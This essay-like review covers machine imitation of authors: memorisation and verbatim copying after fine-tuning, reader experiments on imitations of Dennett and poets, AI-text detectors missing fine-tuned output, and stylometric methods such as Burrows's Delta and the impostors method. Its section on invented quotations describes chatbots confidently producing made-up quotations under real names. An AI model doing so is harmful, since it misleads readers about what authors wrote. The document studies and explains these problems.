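When a model has memorised a passage, it gives each successive token a probability close to 1, so it can reproduce the passage nearly word for word. A convincing imitation may therefore contain text the author actually wrote.

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books not used in the fine-tuning. The models reproduced as much as 85 to 90 per cent of some of these books, including one unbroken stretch of more than 460 words. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had never copied more than 26 words in a row. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone made the models reproduce passages by more than thirty unrelated authors, which they must have retained from their original training. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels had much the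 same effect, while fine-tuning on artificial stories had almost none.

Liu and colleagues' 85 to 90 per cent figure includes every match of five or more words across 100 attempts at each passage, so any single attempt would contain much less copying. When they tested books by authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, about three quarters of the matching words were in runs of only five to nine.

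Models also copy passages that are related in meaning to the prompt. Summaries of 23 different parts of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* all led to the same excerpt. Someone who asks a fine-tuned model for new thoughts on fear in Lewis's manner might unknowingly get one of his real sentences about fear. Chakrabarty and colleagues report no verbatim copying in their imitations. But each of their fine-tuned models produced only one excerpt, and their overlap score compares it only with the passage it was meant to match, so the score could miss a sentence from a different book.

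A genuine sentence in a suspect letter is therefore poor evidence that the rest is genuine. It could even be a reason for suspicion, like the phrases copied from Rimbaud in "La Chasse spirituelle". But authors also repeat themselves, and Gupta and Ishihara found 58 exact sentence matches among their reviewers' own texts. This problem probably affects famous authors most, since Liu and colleagues found that the models had memorised more of the popular books.

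### Opinions

None of these methods gives a model a reliable way to work out what an author would have thought. In the experiments with samples and with fine-tuning, the researchers gave the model the content to express, so success shows only that a model can put a given thought into an author's style, not that the author would have had that thought.

Perplexity helps to explain why a model can match an author's style but get his opinions wrong. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token essay as Lewis about some modern proposal, and when it reaches the verdict it gives "reject" a probability of 0.6 and "accept" a probability of 0.3. Picking "accept" instead of "reject" changes the sum of logarithms by 0.69, which raises the perplexity of the whole essay by less than a tenth of one per cent. The sentences that follow would adapt to either word and could be equally fluent. Training minimises the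 same kind of average, so it rewards predicting the many ordinary words correctly far more than reaching the right conclusion.

A model can reproduce opinions that an author stated often, especially after fine-tuning. On questions the author never discussed, it has to draw on other people's text and on its default style, which can change the argument as well as the wording. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* connects the missing pronouns in the essays it examines with a loss of first-person argument from experience, which Lewis used often. An author's views may also have changed, and a corpus that mixes early and late books does not mark which views the author abandoned.

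### Invented quotations

When a user asks for a quotation from Friedrich Hayek about social experiments, the most probable reply is a short, weighty sentence in quotation marks. If the model has memorised a real one, it will probably reproduce it. If not, many plausible sentences are possible, and the model still produces one of them. It generates the quotation marks in the same way as any other token, and a model working from its training alone does not check whether the sentence exists. Training on raters' preferences may make this worse if they prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance.

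The result tends to have the right subject and the wrong words. Goodwin's Webster quotation has the same flaw, though it is unclear whether a person or an AI made it up. A chatbot that searches the web before answering can avoid some of these errors, but it can also find an earlier false quotation and repeat it.

Asking a model the same question several times is a rough test for invented quotations, since a memorised line should come back in the same words and an invented one will often change. The test fails when a false quotation is so common that the model has memorised it. This may well be true of the line about humility falsely attributed to Lewis, which a model could have memorised with his name attached.

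## Experiments with human readers

Software can often recognise a machine's imitation of an author, but most people who come across a suspect text must rely on their own judgement. Several research groups have measured how well readers recognise such imitations, although none has tested exactly the situation a fact-checker faces.

### Picking out the real Dennett

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) set the early benchmark for imitations of an intellectual. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on 15 books and 269 articles by Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on consciousness and free will. Dennett, who died in 2024, supplied the texts himself.

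The researchers wrote ten questions on subjects across Dennett's work. He answered each one in writing, in 40 to 122 words, before the model produced anything. They then collected four answers to each question from the model. They threw out answers that were too short, one that discussed Dennett in the third person, and one that might have caused offence, but they did not select answers for how convincing they were. They also made the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that readers couldn't identify the model's answers by their typography, as readers may have done in Gupta and Ishihara's test with Amazon reviews.

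Readers saw the five answers to each question in random order and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of his work, were right 51 per cent of the time, although the researchers had predicted at least 80 per cent. The 302 readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog did about as well, at 48 per cent. Another 98 ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, had to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and were right 24 per cent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance.

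An accuracy of 51 per cent sounds like a coin toss, but it is a good deal better than that when four of the five options are wrong. As a rough conversion, suppose that a reader recognises Dennett's answer in a share k of cases and guesses at random in the rest. The score is then

score = k + (1 − k)/5

If the experts either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed at random, their score of 51 per cent means they recognised it about 39 per cent of the time, roughly half the 75 per cent implied by the predicted score of 80 per cent. They would then have scored about 69 per cent in a choice between two answers. These figures are only approximate, because real readers can also rule out one or two bad answers before guessing. With 25 experts, the 51 per cent itself has a margin of error of about nine points either way.

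The experts did worst on a question about whether anyone could build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have none, because they can't act on them, and joked that nobody had improved on the traditional method, "have a baby". Only five of the 25 experts chose his answer. Eleven chose a machine answer with the line "I think that some of the robots we've built already do", which also cited the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT. Eight chose a different machine answer.

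The mistake was reasonable, because some of Dennett's early work seems to invite a liberal attitude to beliefs in machines. He later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence, since he did think a chess computer was a very limited sort of agent with beliefs about its pieces. The experts preferred an answer that resembled his published work to the one he actually gave. Something similar happened with a question about free will. Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning that he thought people could be free even if physical causes determine everything they do. Eleven experts chose a machine answer that made a standard compatibilist point, and eight chose Dennett's, which ended with a joke about having to institutionalise the questioner. This preference would help a forger, because a model trained on an author's work tends to repeat the author's usual positions, whereas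 real authors joke, leave things out and change their minds.

Two questions were easy for a different reason: Dennett called the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model used surnames or, once, only pronouns. The experts got these two right 80 and 76 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 44 per cent on the other eight. The clue is useful, but only to readers who know how the author spoke to his friends, which a forger could also learn from published letters. On two further questions, about the nature of the self and the suffering of animals, the experts scored 72 and 64 per cent, and those who discussed it afterwards attributed their success to Dennett's style and content.

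One expert mistook a model's answer for Dennett's, although in it "Dennett" said he was working on a book called *Freedom Evolves* that would "appear next year". The book came out in 2003, nearly twenty years before the experiment. The model probably learned the claim from something Dennett wrote in about 2002, when it was true. In a forged letter dated 2002, the same sentence would look like evidence of authenticity.

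Everyone also rated each answer from 1 to 5. The experts rated how much it sounded like Dennett, and the ordinary participants, who did not know his work, rated how much it sounded like a real human philosopher. The experts gave one of their two lowest ratings, 1.20, to a vague answer describing consciousness as one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe". The ordinary participants gave it 3.59, higher than their average of 3.11 for Dennett's own answers. Both groups may have been right, since a human philosopher could well write such an answer, though Dennett probably wouldn't.

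Schwitzgebel and colleagues also checked whether the model was repeating its training texts. They found 21 matches of six or more words, nearly all of them stock phrases. But the model's answers contained 124 different five-word strings from Dennett's corpus in 3,240 words, while Dennett's had 18 in 745 words, so the model used his habitual phrases at about one and a half times his own rate. The researchers suggest that the model may be a "supernormal" Dennett in this respect. Given these counts, readers who take familiar phrases as a sign of the real author would probably favour the model's answers slightly.

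### Poems in the manner of dead poets

Brian Porter and the philosopher of science Edouard Machery published the best-known experiment with dead authors in 2024. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, all but one of them dead, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Sylvia Plath. For each poet, they used the first five poems it produced, regardless of quality, and five real ones that were not very famous, according to Davis (2024) in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports that each of the 1,634 participants read the ten poems for one poet and judged which were real. The participants were right 46.6 per cent of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

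This is slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that the participants relied on cues that misled them. When they explained their answers, they said "doesn't make sense" more often about the real poems than about ChatGPT's. They seem to have expected a famous poet to be clear and a machine to be confusing, but in this collection ChatGPT's poems were the clearer ones. In a second experiment, participants rated poems on fourteen qualities, such as beauty and wit, and tended to prefer ChatGPT's. Pitt Magazine's *If ChatGPT wrote this poem, would you like it more?* (2025) quotes Machery's conclusion that such poems are now "more human than human".

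Davis, a computer scientist, thinks this claim is misleading because the two sets of poems are easy to tell apart. He proposes classifying a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB. This rule is right for about 88 per cent of the poems in each set. He infers that the participants had a mistaken idea of what ChatGPT writes, and would have scored very high if they had first seen five examples of each kind.

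Davis didn't test that prediction, although it is plausible. He made the rule after looking at the same hundred poems, and it labels all five of the genuine Shakespeare sonnets among them as machine-made. He also tried it on an anthology of 702 human-written poems, where it was 85 per cent accurate, wrongly flagging about a hundred. The rule describes patterns in ChatGPT-3.5's verse and would not help anyone decide whether Shakespeare wrote a newly found sonnet.

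Davis also noticed that some of the imitations contained the poets' own lines. One of ChatGPT's Chaucer poems was the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, so participants who recognised it as Chaucer's were marked wrong. A Byron imitation began with a genuine first line, and a Dickinson imitation with a whole genuine stanza.

Porter and Machery found that participants with more experience of poetry did not do measurably better. But about 90 per cent of all participants read poetry a few times a year or less, so the experiment had few experienced readers to compare. *What genre of writing is AI-generated poetry?* (Jessica, 2024) describes how its author took a quiz based on the study's poems. She had written poetry seriously for years and had done a master's degree at a programme that Allen Ginsberg, one of the ten poets, helped to found. She got every answer right with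 little effort. She is only one reader, and people who find a quiz easy are more likely to write about it, but her result fits Davis's view that readers who knew what to look for could see the differences.

### Trained writers against fine-tuned models

Chakrabarty and colleagues used better readers and better imitations. They chose 50 acclaimed authors and had 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes imitate them in excerpts of up to 450 words, for $75 each. They gave the same instructions to three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), including 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of the excerpt's content. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the works of 30 of the authors.

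The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a machine, without knowing which was which. No writer judged his or her own work. When judging stylistic fidelity, participants saw the author's original passage next to the pair and decided which excerpt captured the style better. They judged writing quality from the pair alone.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability p, the odds of choosing it are p/(1 − p) and the odds of choosing the person's are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

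odds ratio = (p/(1 − p))²

A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers favoured the human writer. Because of the square, the ratio overstates how much more often readers chose one writer over the other. The trained writers' ratio of 8.16 for the style of fine-tuned imitations corresponds to a p of 0.74, so they chose the machine about three times as often as the person, not eight times. The table gives each ratio with the share of choices that went to the machine.

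| Readers and kind of imitation | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, prompted | 0.16 (29%) | 0.13 (27%) |
| General readers, prompted | 1.06 (51%) | 1.82 (57%) |
| Trained writers, fine-tuned | 8.16 (74%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, fine-tuned | 16.65 (80%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The trained writers clearly preferred human imitations to those from prompted models, but they preferred imitations from fine-tuned models to the human ones. The general readers had no preference on style between prompted and human imitations, and they hardly agreed with one another, so their judgment of any one excerpt would be of little use to a checker. Chakrabarty and Dhillon report that one general reader complained that the sentences in a David Foster Wallace imitation were "unbearably long". Wallace was famous for very long sentences, so a reader who did not know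 his work would have marked down the better imitation.

The detector results followed the same pattern as the trained writers' choices. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts, only one of the thirty fine-tuned excerpts, and none of the human ones. GPTZero, another detector, flagged 91 per cent of the prompted excerpts and none of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the trained writers were much less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, while the general readers were far less sensitive to this difference. The writers and the software were probably responding to some of the same signs of the models' default style, which fine-tuning had mostly removed.

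The median cost was $81 per author, including 100,000 words of raw output. The researchers compare this with the roughly $25,000 one of their writers would earn for a manuscript of that length, but acknowledge that turning the raw output into a publishable book would take a lot of human work. Forging a single essay or letter would take much less editing, so cost is unlikely to deter a forger.

These results do not show that readers mistook the machine's prose for the author's. Judges compared it with another person's imitation, and imitating Salman Rushdie convincingly for $75 is hard. Chakrabarty and Dhillon explain that they couldn't use the real author's text for comparison because judges might have read it before or found it online. Schwitzgebel and colleagues avoided this problem by having Dennett, who was then alive, write new answers. Repeating their experiment with a dead writer would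 require genuine passages that readers have never seen, such as unpublished letters.

The fine-tuning results also cover only living authors, because the researchers wanted to study the effect on living authors' incomes. Their evidence on dead authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf and William Faulkner, therefore comes only from prompted imitation. But there is no obvious reason why fine-tuning would work less well on Woolf than on a living novelist.

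Chakrabarty and colleagues support their findings with a New York Times quiz from March 2026, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages by people and by AI, and 54 per cent preferred the AI's. The human passages included work by Cormac McCarthy, Ursula Le Guin and Carl Sagan, according to Cobb County Courier's *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*. All three are dead, but the quiz did not test imitation, because the Times had asked the AI to write a version of each passage "using its own voice", as quoted in *AI or Humans?* (2026). The quiz is decent evidence about readers' taste but little evidence about whether they would accept a new page under McCarthy's name.

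### What the writers made of it

A few weeks after the judging, the researchers interviewed 21 of the 28 writers and told them which excerpts were AI-generated. Several were shaken. One said she was "pretty horrified" and had thought she was better at recognizing AI writing. Another, who often edits high-school essays and considered herself good at spotting AI in them, found the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". A third admitted judging mainly by readability and worried about having chosen the easier excerpt over the more original one.

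This is weaker evidence about detection than it sounds. The writers had judged quality and style without knowing that an AI was involved, and a person can prefer a machine's paragraph and still be able to identify it when asked. Before each interview, the researchers also sent the writer fifteen pairs in which a judge had preferred the machine's text. In ten, it had beaten the writer's own work, and in the other five the writer had picked it over a colleague's. The machine had lost many of the other comparisons, especially the prompted ones, so the writers were reacting to a selection of its wins.

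One writer said the experience made her feel she would have to run all her students' work through AI checkers, but a checker would have missed 29 of the 30 excerpts from fine-tuned models.

### Genuine prose that readers reject

A reader who suspects everything will catch every fake but will also reject genuine texts. The Dennett experiment couldn't measure this error, because each set of answers contained exactly one real one. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) asked 63 university lecturers to judge excerpts resembling German academic writing. According to *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, the lecturers recognised 57 per cent of the AI texts and 64 per cent of the human ones, so they mistook more than a third of the human texts for AI-generated ones.

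Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TimeCapsule*, trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875, so that it would imitate a period rather than an author. They showed twenty paragraphs to two English scholars who knew the literature of the century well. Ten came from the model and ten were genuine, including some by Charles Dickens and Anthony Trollope. The scholars called the model's paragraphs machine-made in 16 of 20 judgements, but they also called the genuine paragraphs machine-made in 9 of 20. They were therefore less than twice as likely to call a paragraph machine-made when it was fake as when it was real Victorian prose.

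Two people are too few to support a general rate, so their reasons are more informative than the totals. One scholar identified all ten of the model's paragraphs, partly because they were a little clearer than real Victorian writing, but rejected a passage by Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected a passage by Dickens because it contained the phrase "brick-and-mortar", which he took for an anachronism from the age of Amazon, although the phrase existed in the nineteenth century. He accepted a generated passage about life in a country parish, despite its stray asterisks, because he thought it was boring enough to be authentic.

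Readers can reliably identify an anachronism only if they know the history of the language. The remark about "no electronics" in the fake Neville Goddard lecture was a useful clue because it is well known when electronic gadgets became common. A hunch about when a phrase entered English needs checking in a historical dictionary, which would have kept readers from wrongly judging the Dickens passage fake.

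Practice with chatbots seems to help readers identify AI writing more than general education does. Across six experiments with 4,600 participants, people identified AI-written self-descriptions 50 to 52 per cent of the time, and in separate work training raised accuracy only to about 55 per cent. But *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites research in which people who used language models for writing every day identified AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and could point to the evidence. They have presumably learned to recognise the models' default style, which would help them spot a quickly prompted fake but would probably help much less with a fine-tuned one. This skill also shows only that a machine was involved, so it would not help them detect a human forgery or recognise a genuine text by Dennett that happened to read like ChatGPT.

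### What the experiments leave out

Readers usually encounter a suspect text on its own, such as a Facebook paragraph under C.S. Lewis's name, with no other version to compare it with and no assurance that any version is genuine. In the Dennett experiment, readers could find the right answer by eliminating the bad ones, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' readers could compare both excerpts with the original. The experts in the Dennett experiment rated his own answers 3.73 out of 5 on average, where 3 meant "somewhat" and 4 meant "a lot" like what he might say. Many would presumably have hesitated over a genuine answer if they had seen it without the alternatives.

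Readers in these experiments also had no access to sources. Schwitzgebel and colleagues told the experts and blog readers not to consult the internet, books, notes or friends, a reasonable rule for an experiment on judgement. A fact-checker would consult all of these. The publication date of *Freedom Evolves* takes seconds to find, and a search would have exposed ChatGPT's Chaucer. Looking things up would not help detect an answer like the one about robots, which contained nothing false and was close to things Dennett had published.

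The texts were also short, with 37 to 146 words in the Dennett answers and at most 450 in the excerpts from the writers' experiment. A longer text gives the reader more chances to catch a mistake. If a reader has a one-in-ten chance of noticing something wrong in each hundred words, the chance of noticing at least one thing in a 3,000-word essay is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. This estimate is optimistic, because a forger can correct a long text before releasing it, and readers who have accepted the first page may stop looking. But a long essay also has to sustain an argument, which none of these experiments tested. In a pilot with a smaller model, Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that longer outputs looked like extended philosophical arguments at first glance, and left closer study to others.

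They also expect that experts would have exposed the model in conversation by asking follow-up questions. This method works on a chatbot, but the recipient of a dead author's supposedly lost letter cannot question the author.

Readers would probably do worse in practice than in these experiments for other reasons too. The Dennett researchers and Porter and Machery did not select the most convincing outputs, whereas a forger can generate fifty versions and publish the best. Of the 40 machine answers in the Dennett experiment, 31 fooled at least one expert and one drew more than twice as many votes as the real answer, so a forger who knew Dennett's work and discarded the poor answers would easily have beaten the average. The experiments also used GPT-3, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are all several generations behind current models.

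Finally, the people trying to identify Dennett's or Whitman's writing knew that a machine had written some of the texts. A person scrolling past an inspiring quotation usually has no such warning and may never wonder whether a machine wrote it. The two Victorian scholars, who had been warned, rejected genuine writing by Dickens and Trollope.

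## Stylometry: measuring an author's habits

Stylometry replaces readers' impressions with counts, mostly of words so ordinary that readers hardly notice them.

### Why ordinary words identify writers

The classic case is the *Federalist*, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under the pen name "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the new American constitution. Both Hamilton and Madison later claimed to have written the same twelve essays. According to Laramée (2018), Hamilton left a list of who wrote which essays with a friend two days before the 1804 duel that killed him, and Madison contradicted it about ten years later.

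Hamilton and Madison wrote very similarly. In 1941 the statistician Frederick Mosteller and a colleague found that their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, therefore turned to individual words, but had to avoid those that depend on the subject. "War" does not occur in 23 of the 48 papers by Hamilton that they sampled, but it makes up at least 14 of every thousand words in another. Its frequency is better evidence of an essay's subject than of its author. Words such as "of", "to", "by" and "an" occur at fairly steady rates in essays on any subject. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand.

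Mosteller and Wallace combined the evidence from different words using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is under one explanation than under another. In one of their illustrations, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words, Madison uses it 0.5 times, and a disputed 2,000-word essay contains it four times. The probability of four uses is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the finding favours Madison by about ten to one. That is modest evidence, but if the words vary independently, an investigator can multiply their ratios. The final analysis used thirty words.

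The analysis attributed all twelve essays to Madison. To the researchers' surprise, eight very common words, including "to", "of" and "there", distinguished Madison from Hamilton better than "upon" or rarer markers such as "whilst". After reducing the odds to allow for known flaws in the method, Mosteller and Wallace put them at 80 to 1 in Madison's favor for the weakest case, No. 55, at 800 to 1 for No. 56, and higher for the rest. They also warned that the calculation left out "outrageous events", such as an arithmetic blunder or Madison heavily rewriting a draft by Hamilton, so odds of thousands to one might still be too extreme.

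Common words also seem harder to fake. In *Authenticating the Writings of Julius Caesar* (2016), Kestemont, Stover and colleagues point out that earlier scholars often relied on rare, striking words, which imitators notice and copy. Someone imitating Screwtape will remember "My dear Wormwood" but is unlikely to know how often Lewis wrote "of". Psycholinguistic research also suggests that people have less conscious control over how they use common words.

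### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows published a simpler method, Delta, which can compare a text with any number of authors. It is still standard. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses it to compare the novel with the work of several possible authors.

The investigator first lists the n most common words in a comparison corpus of texts by several writers. For each word, he or she works out the average rate of use and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate varies from one writer to another. Each rate in the suspect text, and in each candidate's work, then becomes a z-score:

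z = (rate − average rate) / standard deviation

A z-score of 2 means that a writer uses the word more than average by two standard deviations. Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the text and those of the author:

Delta = (1/n) × the sum of |z(text) − z(author)|

The vertical bars make every gap positive, so a surplus of one word can't cancel a shortage of another. A smaller Delta means a closer match. The table gives invented rates per thousand words for three words and two candidates, with z-scores in brackets.

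| Word | Corpus average | Standard deviation | Suspect text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 52 (−1.0) | 56 (−0.5) | 54 (−0.75) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 26 (−0.8) | 28 (−0.4) | 27 (−0.6) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 7 (+2.0) | 6.5 (+1.5) | 4 (−1.0) |

For Author A, Delta is (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.5)/3, or 0.47. For Author B it is (0.25 + 0.2 + 3.0)/3, or 1.15, so A is the better match. Without the standardising step, B would have been the better match, because the raw differences add up to 6 for B and 6.5 for A. B is also closer to the text on two of the three words. But writers in this corpus differ a lot in how often they use "the" and very little in how often they use "but", so three extra uses of "but" per thousand words are much stronger evidence of a different author than three extra uses of "the".

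*Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) shows that subtracting one z-score from another cancels out the corpus average. The comparison corpus still matters because it supplies the standard deviations. If the investigator added writers to the corpus who vary widely in their use of "but", the word would count for less, and the gap between A and B would shrink.

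Investigators also have to decide which words to count, and how many. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026), a study of two books of the New Testament, gives the usual number as 50 to 500. Pronin and Kazartsev got their best results with 500 to 2,000, and found that words of medium frequency carry much of the information. In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), Evert, Proisl and colleagues found that the pattern across many words is more useful than large deviations in a few. According to Laramée, a test cannot provide meaningful evidence if a small change in the number of words changes which author is the closest match. Many investigators also remove pronouns, as the *Frankenstein* study does. Mosteller and Wallace thought pronouns depended dangerously on context, and a letter will contain more of "I" and "you" than a treatise by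 the same person.

### Line-ups and verification

Delta ranks the candidates, so one of them always comes first. Laramée tried it on *Federalist* No. 64, which scholars agree is Jay's because a draft turned up among his papers. With thirty words, Delta was 1.535 for Jay's other essays, 1.537 for the twelve disputed essays, 1.61 for Madison's and 1.77 for Hamilton's, so Jay came first by only 0.002. If Laramée had left Jay out, the disputed essays would have come first, pointing towards Madison with no sign that the real author was missing.

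Kestemont and colleagues compare this kind of test to a police line-up in which the culprit is assumed to be present. With a suspected forgery, the real writer is usually someone nobody thought to include. If the candidates had been Lewis, J.R.R. Tolkien and G.K. Chesterton, the test would still have matched the devil letter to one of them, quite possibly Lewis, since the letter imitates him.

Authorship verification instead tests whether one given author wrote the text, and the answer can be "no". The simplest version measures the distance between the text and the author's known work, and accepts the text as the author's if the distance is below some threshold. But no single threshold works in every case, because distances depend on the length of the texts, the genre and the author. *Determining if two documents are written by the same author* (Koppel and Winter, 2014) proposed what is now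 known as the impostors method, which avoids this problem by comparing the candidate with other writers instead of using a fixed threshold.

1. The investigator collects undisputed texts by the candidate, and texts by "impostors", writers who could not have written the suspect text but whose work resembles the candidate's in genre, subject and formality.
2. The program picks a random selection of the words to be counted, usually half of them, and a random selection of the impostors' texts.
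3. Using only those words, it measures the distance from the suspect text to each of the candidate's texts and to each selected impostor text, and records whether the closest one is by the candidate.
4. It repeats the second and third steps many times, often 100, with a fresh random selection each time.
5. The score is the share of rounds that the candidate won, from 0 to 1.

The random selection guards against chance similarities. A text that resembles the candidate's work only because of a few words will lose the rounds that leave those words out, so it needs many small similarities to win consistently.

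*Authorship verification with the package ‘stylo’*, a tutorial for a widely used program, applies the method to *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel that J.K. Rowling published as Robert Galbraith. Rowling scored 1.00, and Tolkien and C.S. Lewis scored 0. The thriller writer Harlan Coben scored 0.34, perhaps because his books are closer in genre, and the tutorial treats this score as hard to interpret. It recommends testing the program on texts of known authorship to find the range of scores in which it tends to be wrong, and drawing no conclusion from scores in that range. For a collection of novels from the American South, the range was 0.43 to 0.55.

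The score is not a probability. Nagy (2024) explains in *Bootstrap Distance Imposters* that it depends on the length of the texts, their language, how much of the candidate's work is available, and how similar the impostors are. A score of 1.00 for Lewis against a pool of modern crime writers would mean only that the text is more like Lewis than like modern crime fiction. Nagy's version of the method also records how much closer to the text, or further from it, the candidate was than the impostors in each round. If the differences centre on zero, the real author may be someone outside the test. If they are mostly negative, the text is more like one of the impostors.

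Kestemont and colleagues checked the impostors method on modern texts and on Latin texts of known authorship, then used it on the commentaries on Julius Caesar's wars. Caesar wrote some of the commentaries, and his general Aulus Hirtius claimed a part in the rest. The results supported Hirtius's claim to part of the collection.

### The fifteenth Oz book

L. Frank Baum, who created the Land of Oz, died in 1919. Two years later, his publisher issued the fifteenth Oz book under his name, although Ruth Plumly Thompson, who later continued the series, had written it. Because this false attribution is well documented, it is a good test of stylometry.

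Stropkay and colleagues tested the book with their single-author models and attributed it to the author whose model had the lowest loss on it. The eight novelists in their main trial included Baum and Thompson, whose styles were so similar that each one's model did relatively well on the other's books.

The researchers compared models trained on Baum's undisputed Oz books with models trained on Thompson's. The Thompson models had the lower loss on the disputed book. Because the models might have learned the names of characters one author wrote about more often, the researchers also tested them on a non-Oz book by each author, and the models matched both books to the correct author.

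This confirmed what scholars already believed and what a statistical study had found in 2003. The test compared only Baum and Thompson, so it could not have detected a third writer. In the main trial, the researchers trained each author's model on 643,041 tokens, roughly half a million words, and measured its loss over whole books. Few people who want to check a single letter have that much text. The method's result also comes without an explanation, whereas with Delta an investigator can list the words that contributed most.

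### How much text is enough

Delta is of little use on a text as short as a Facebook paragraph. In a text of 300 words, one "but" equals 3.3 uses per thousand words. With the invented figures above, adding or deleting one "but" would move the z-score by 3.3, more than the gap on that word between the suspect text and Author B. In a text of 5,000 words, it would move the z-score by only 0.2.

In *Does Size Matter?* (2010), Eder looked for the shortest sample that gives stable results. His early tests suggested about 5,000 words, and more than 60 per cent of attributions were wrong when the samples had 1,000. His later *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowered the minimum to less than 2,000 words, but only for texts in which the author's habits are clear. For some texts, 20,000 words were not enough, and the program never attributed a few novels correctly at any length. An investigator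 can tell which novels are like this only if the author is already known.

In *Question on sample size* (Evans and Hoover, 2018), an online exchange, the stylometrist David Hoover is more optimistic. He reports good results with texts of 500 words and even fewer, although results typically weaken as samples get shorter. But most false quotations are shorter than 500 words, and the longest answer in the experiment on Dennett was less than a third of that length.

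Essays of moderate length can also be hard to attribute. *Federalist* No. 55 is about 2,000 words long, but Mosteller and Wallace found that it contains few of the words that distinguish Hamilton's writing from Madison's. Their main analysis attributed it to Madison, while a simpler method they also tried leaned slightly towards Hamilton. Hoover says that in his own tests the essay "almost always goes to Hamilton". These results cannot all be right unless both men contributed to the essay, and Laramée notes that later research suggests they wrote more of the *Federalist* together than people used to think.

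No. 54 was probably misattributed, though only tentatively. In December 1959, Mosteller said in a lecture that it seemed closer to Hamilton, while ten of the other disputed papers were probably Madison's, according to *Statistician Identifies Federalist Authors* (1959), a report in Harvard's student newspaper. By 1963 he and Wallace had attributed it to Madison at odds of more than a million to one, before the reductions they recommended. The change came from better methods, so a result from an early version of any method deserves caution. In a survey of the field, Stamatatos (2009) describes how a technique called CUSUM gained publicity and courts accepted it as expert evidence. It is his main example of methods whose impressive early results made many people think that the problem was nearly solved.

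### Genre, period, editors and translators

An author's habits vary with the kind of writing. The stylo tutorial notes that Truman Capote's *In Cold Blood*, an account of a real murder, is hard to match to Capote when the comparison texts are novels, although one variant of Delta does noticeably better than the others. Lewis wrote children's stories, literary history, broadcasts and thousands of letters. A poor match between a supposedly lost letter and the Narnia books would be weak evidence that the letter is fake. The right comparison is with his other letters, preferably from the same years.

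Language also changes over time, and the changes affect all writers of a period. When Pronin and Kazartsev mapped 639 Russian works by 89 authors, from the eighteenth century to the twenty-first, the texts tended to group by date. This helps expose a careless modern fake of an old author, but it also means that the impostors must come from the candidate's own period. If they are all modern, any genuine text from the 1940s may look like Lewis's, whoever wrote it.

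Editors can change the words that an investigator counts. Mosteller and Wallace worked mainly from an early book edition of the *Federalist*, and by the time they learned that it differed from the original newspapers, it was too late to redo their calculations. Hamilton had added a "whilst", a word that favours Madison, to No. 51 when he prepared the book. The book also omitted an "upon" from No. 58, and restoring it would have cut the odds in Madison's favour by a factor of about 16. Those odds were high enough that the conclusion still held, but in a closer case a single editorial change could have reversed it.

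Borrowed text has a similar effect. The evidence on No. 20, one of three papers that both men worked on, was unusually mixed. Madison's notes suggest that he took much of it from the seventeenth-century diplomat Sir William Temple, and Mosteller and Wallace wondered whether they were partly measuring Temple's habits. A test of a letter that quotes the Bible at length, or of a fake that contains several of the author's real sentences, would also partly measure the habits of whoever wrote the borrowed text.

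Translation is worse, because it replaces nearly all the common words. Latin has no word for "the", so every "the" in an English version of Cicero is the translator's. For this reason, Stropkay and colleagues used only authors who wrote in English. Kestemont and colleagues avoided the problem by working on Caesar's Latin, and counted short strings of letters as well as whole words, since Latin expresses much of its grammar through word endings. If a suspect text exists only in English and its supposed author wrote in German, there is no original text in which to count words. An investigator could at most compare it with other work by the same translator, if one is named, which would help to show who translated it.

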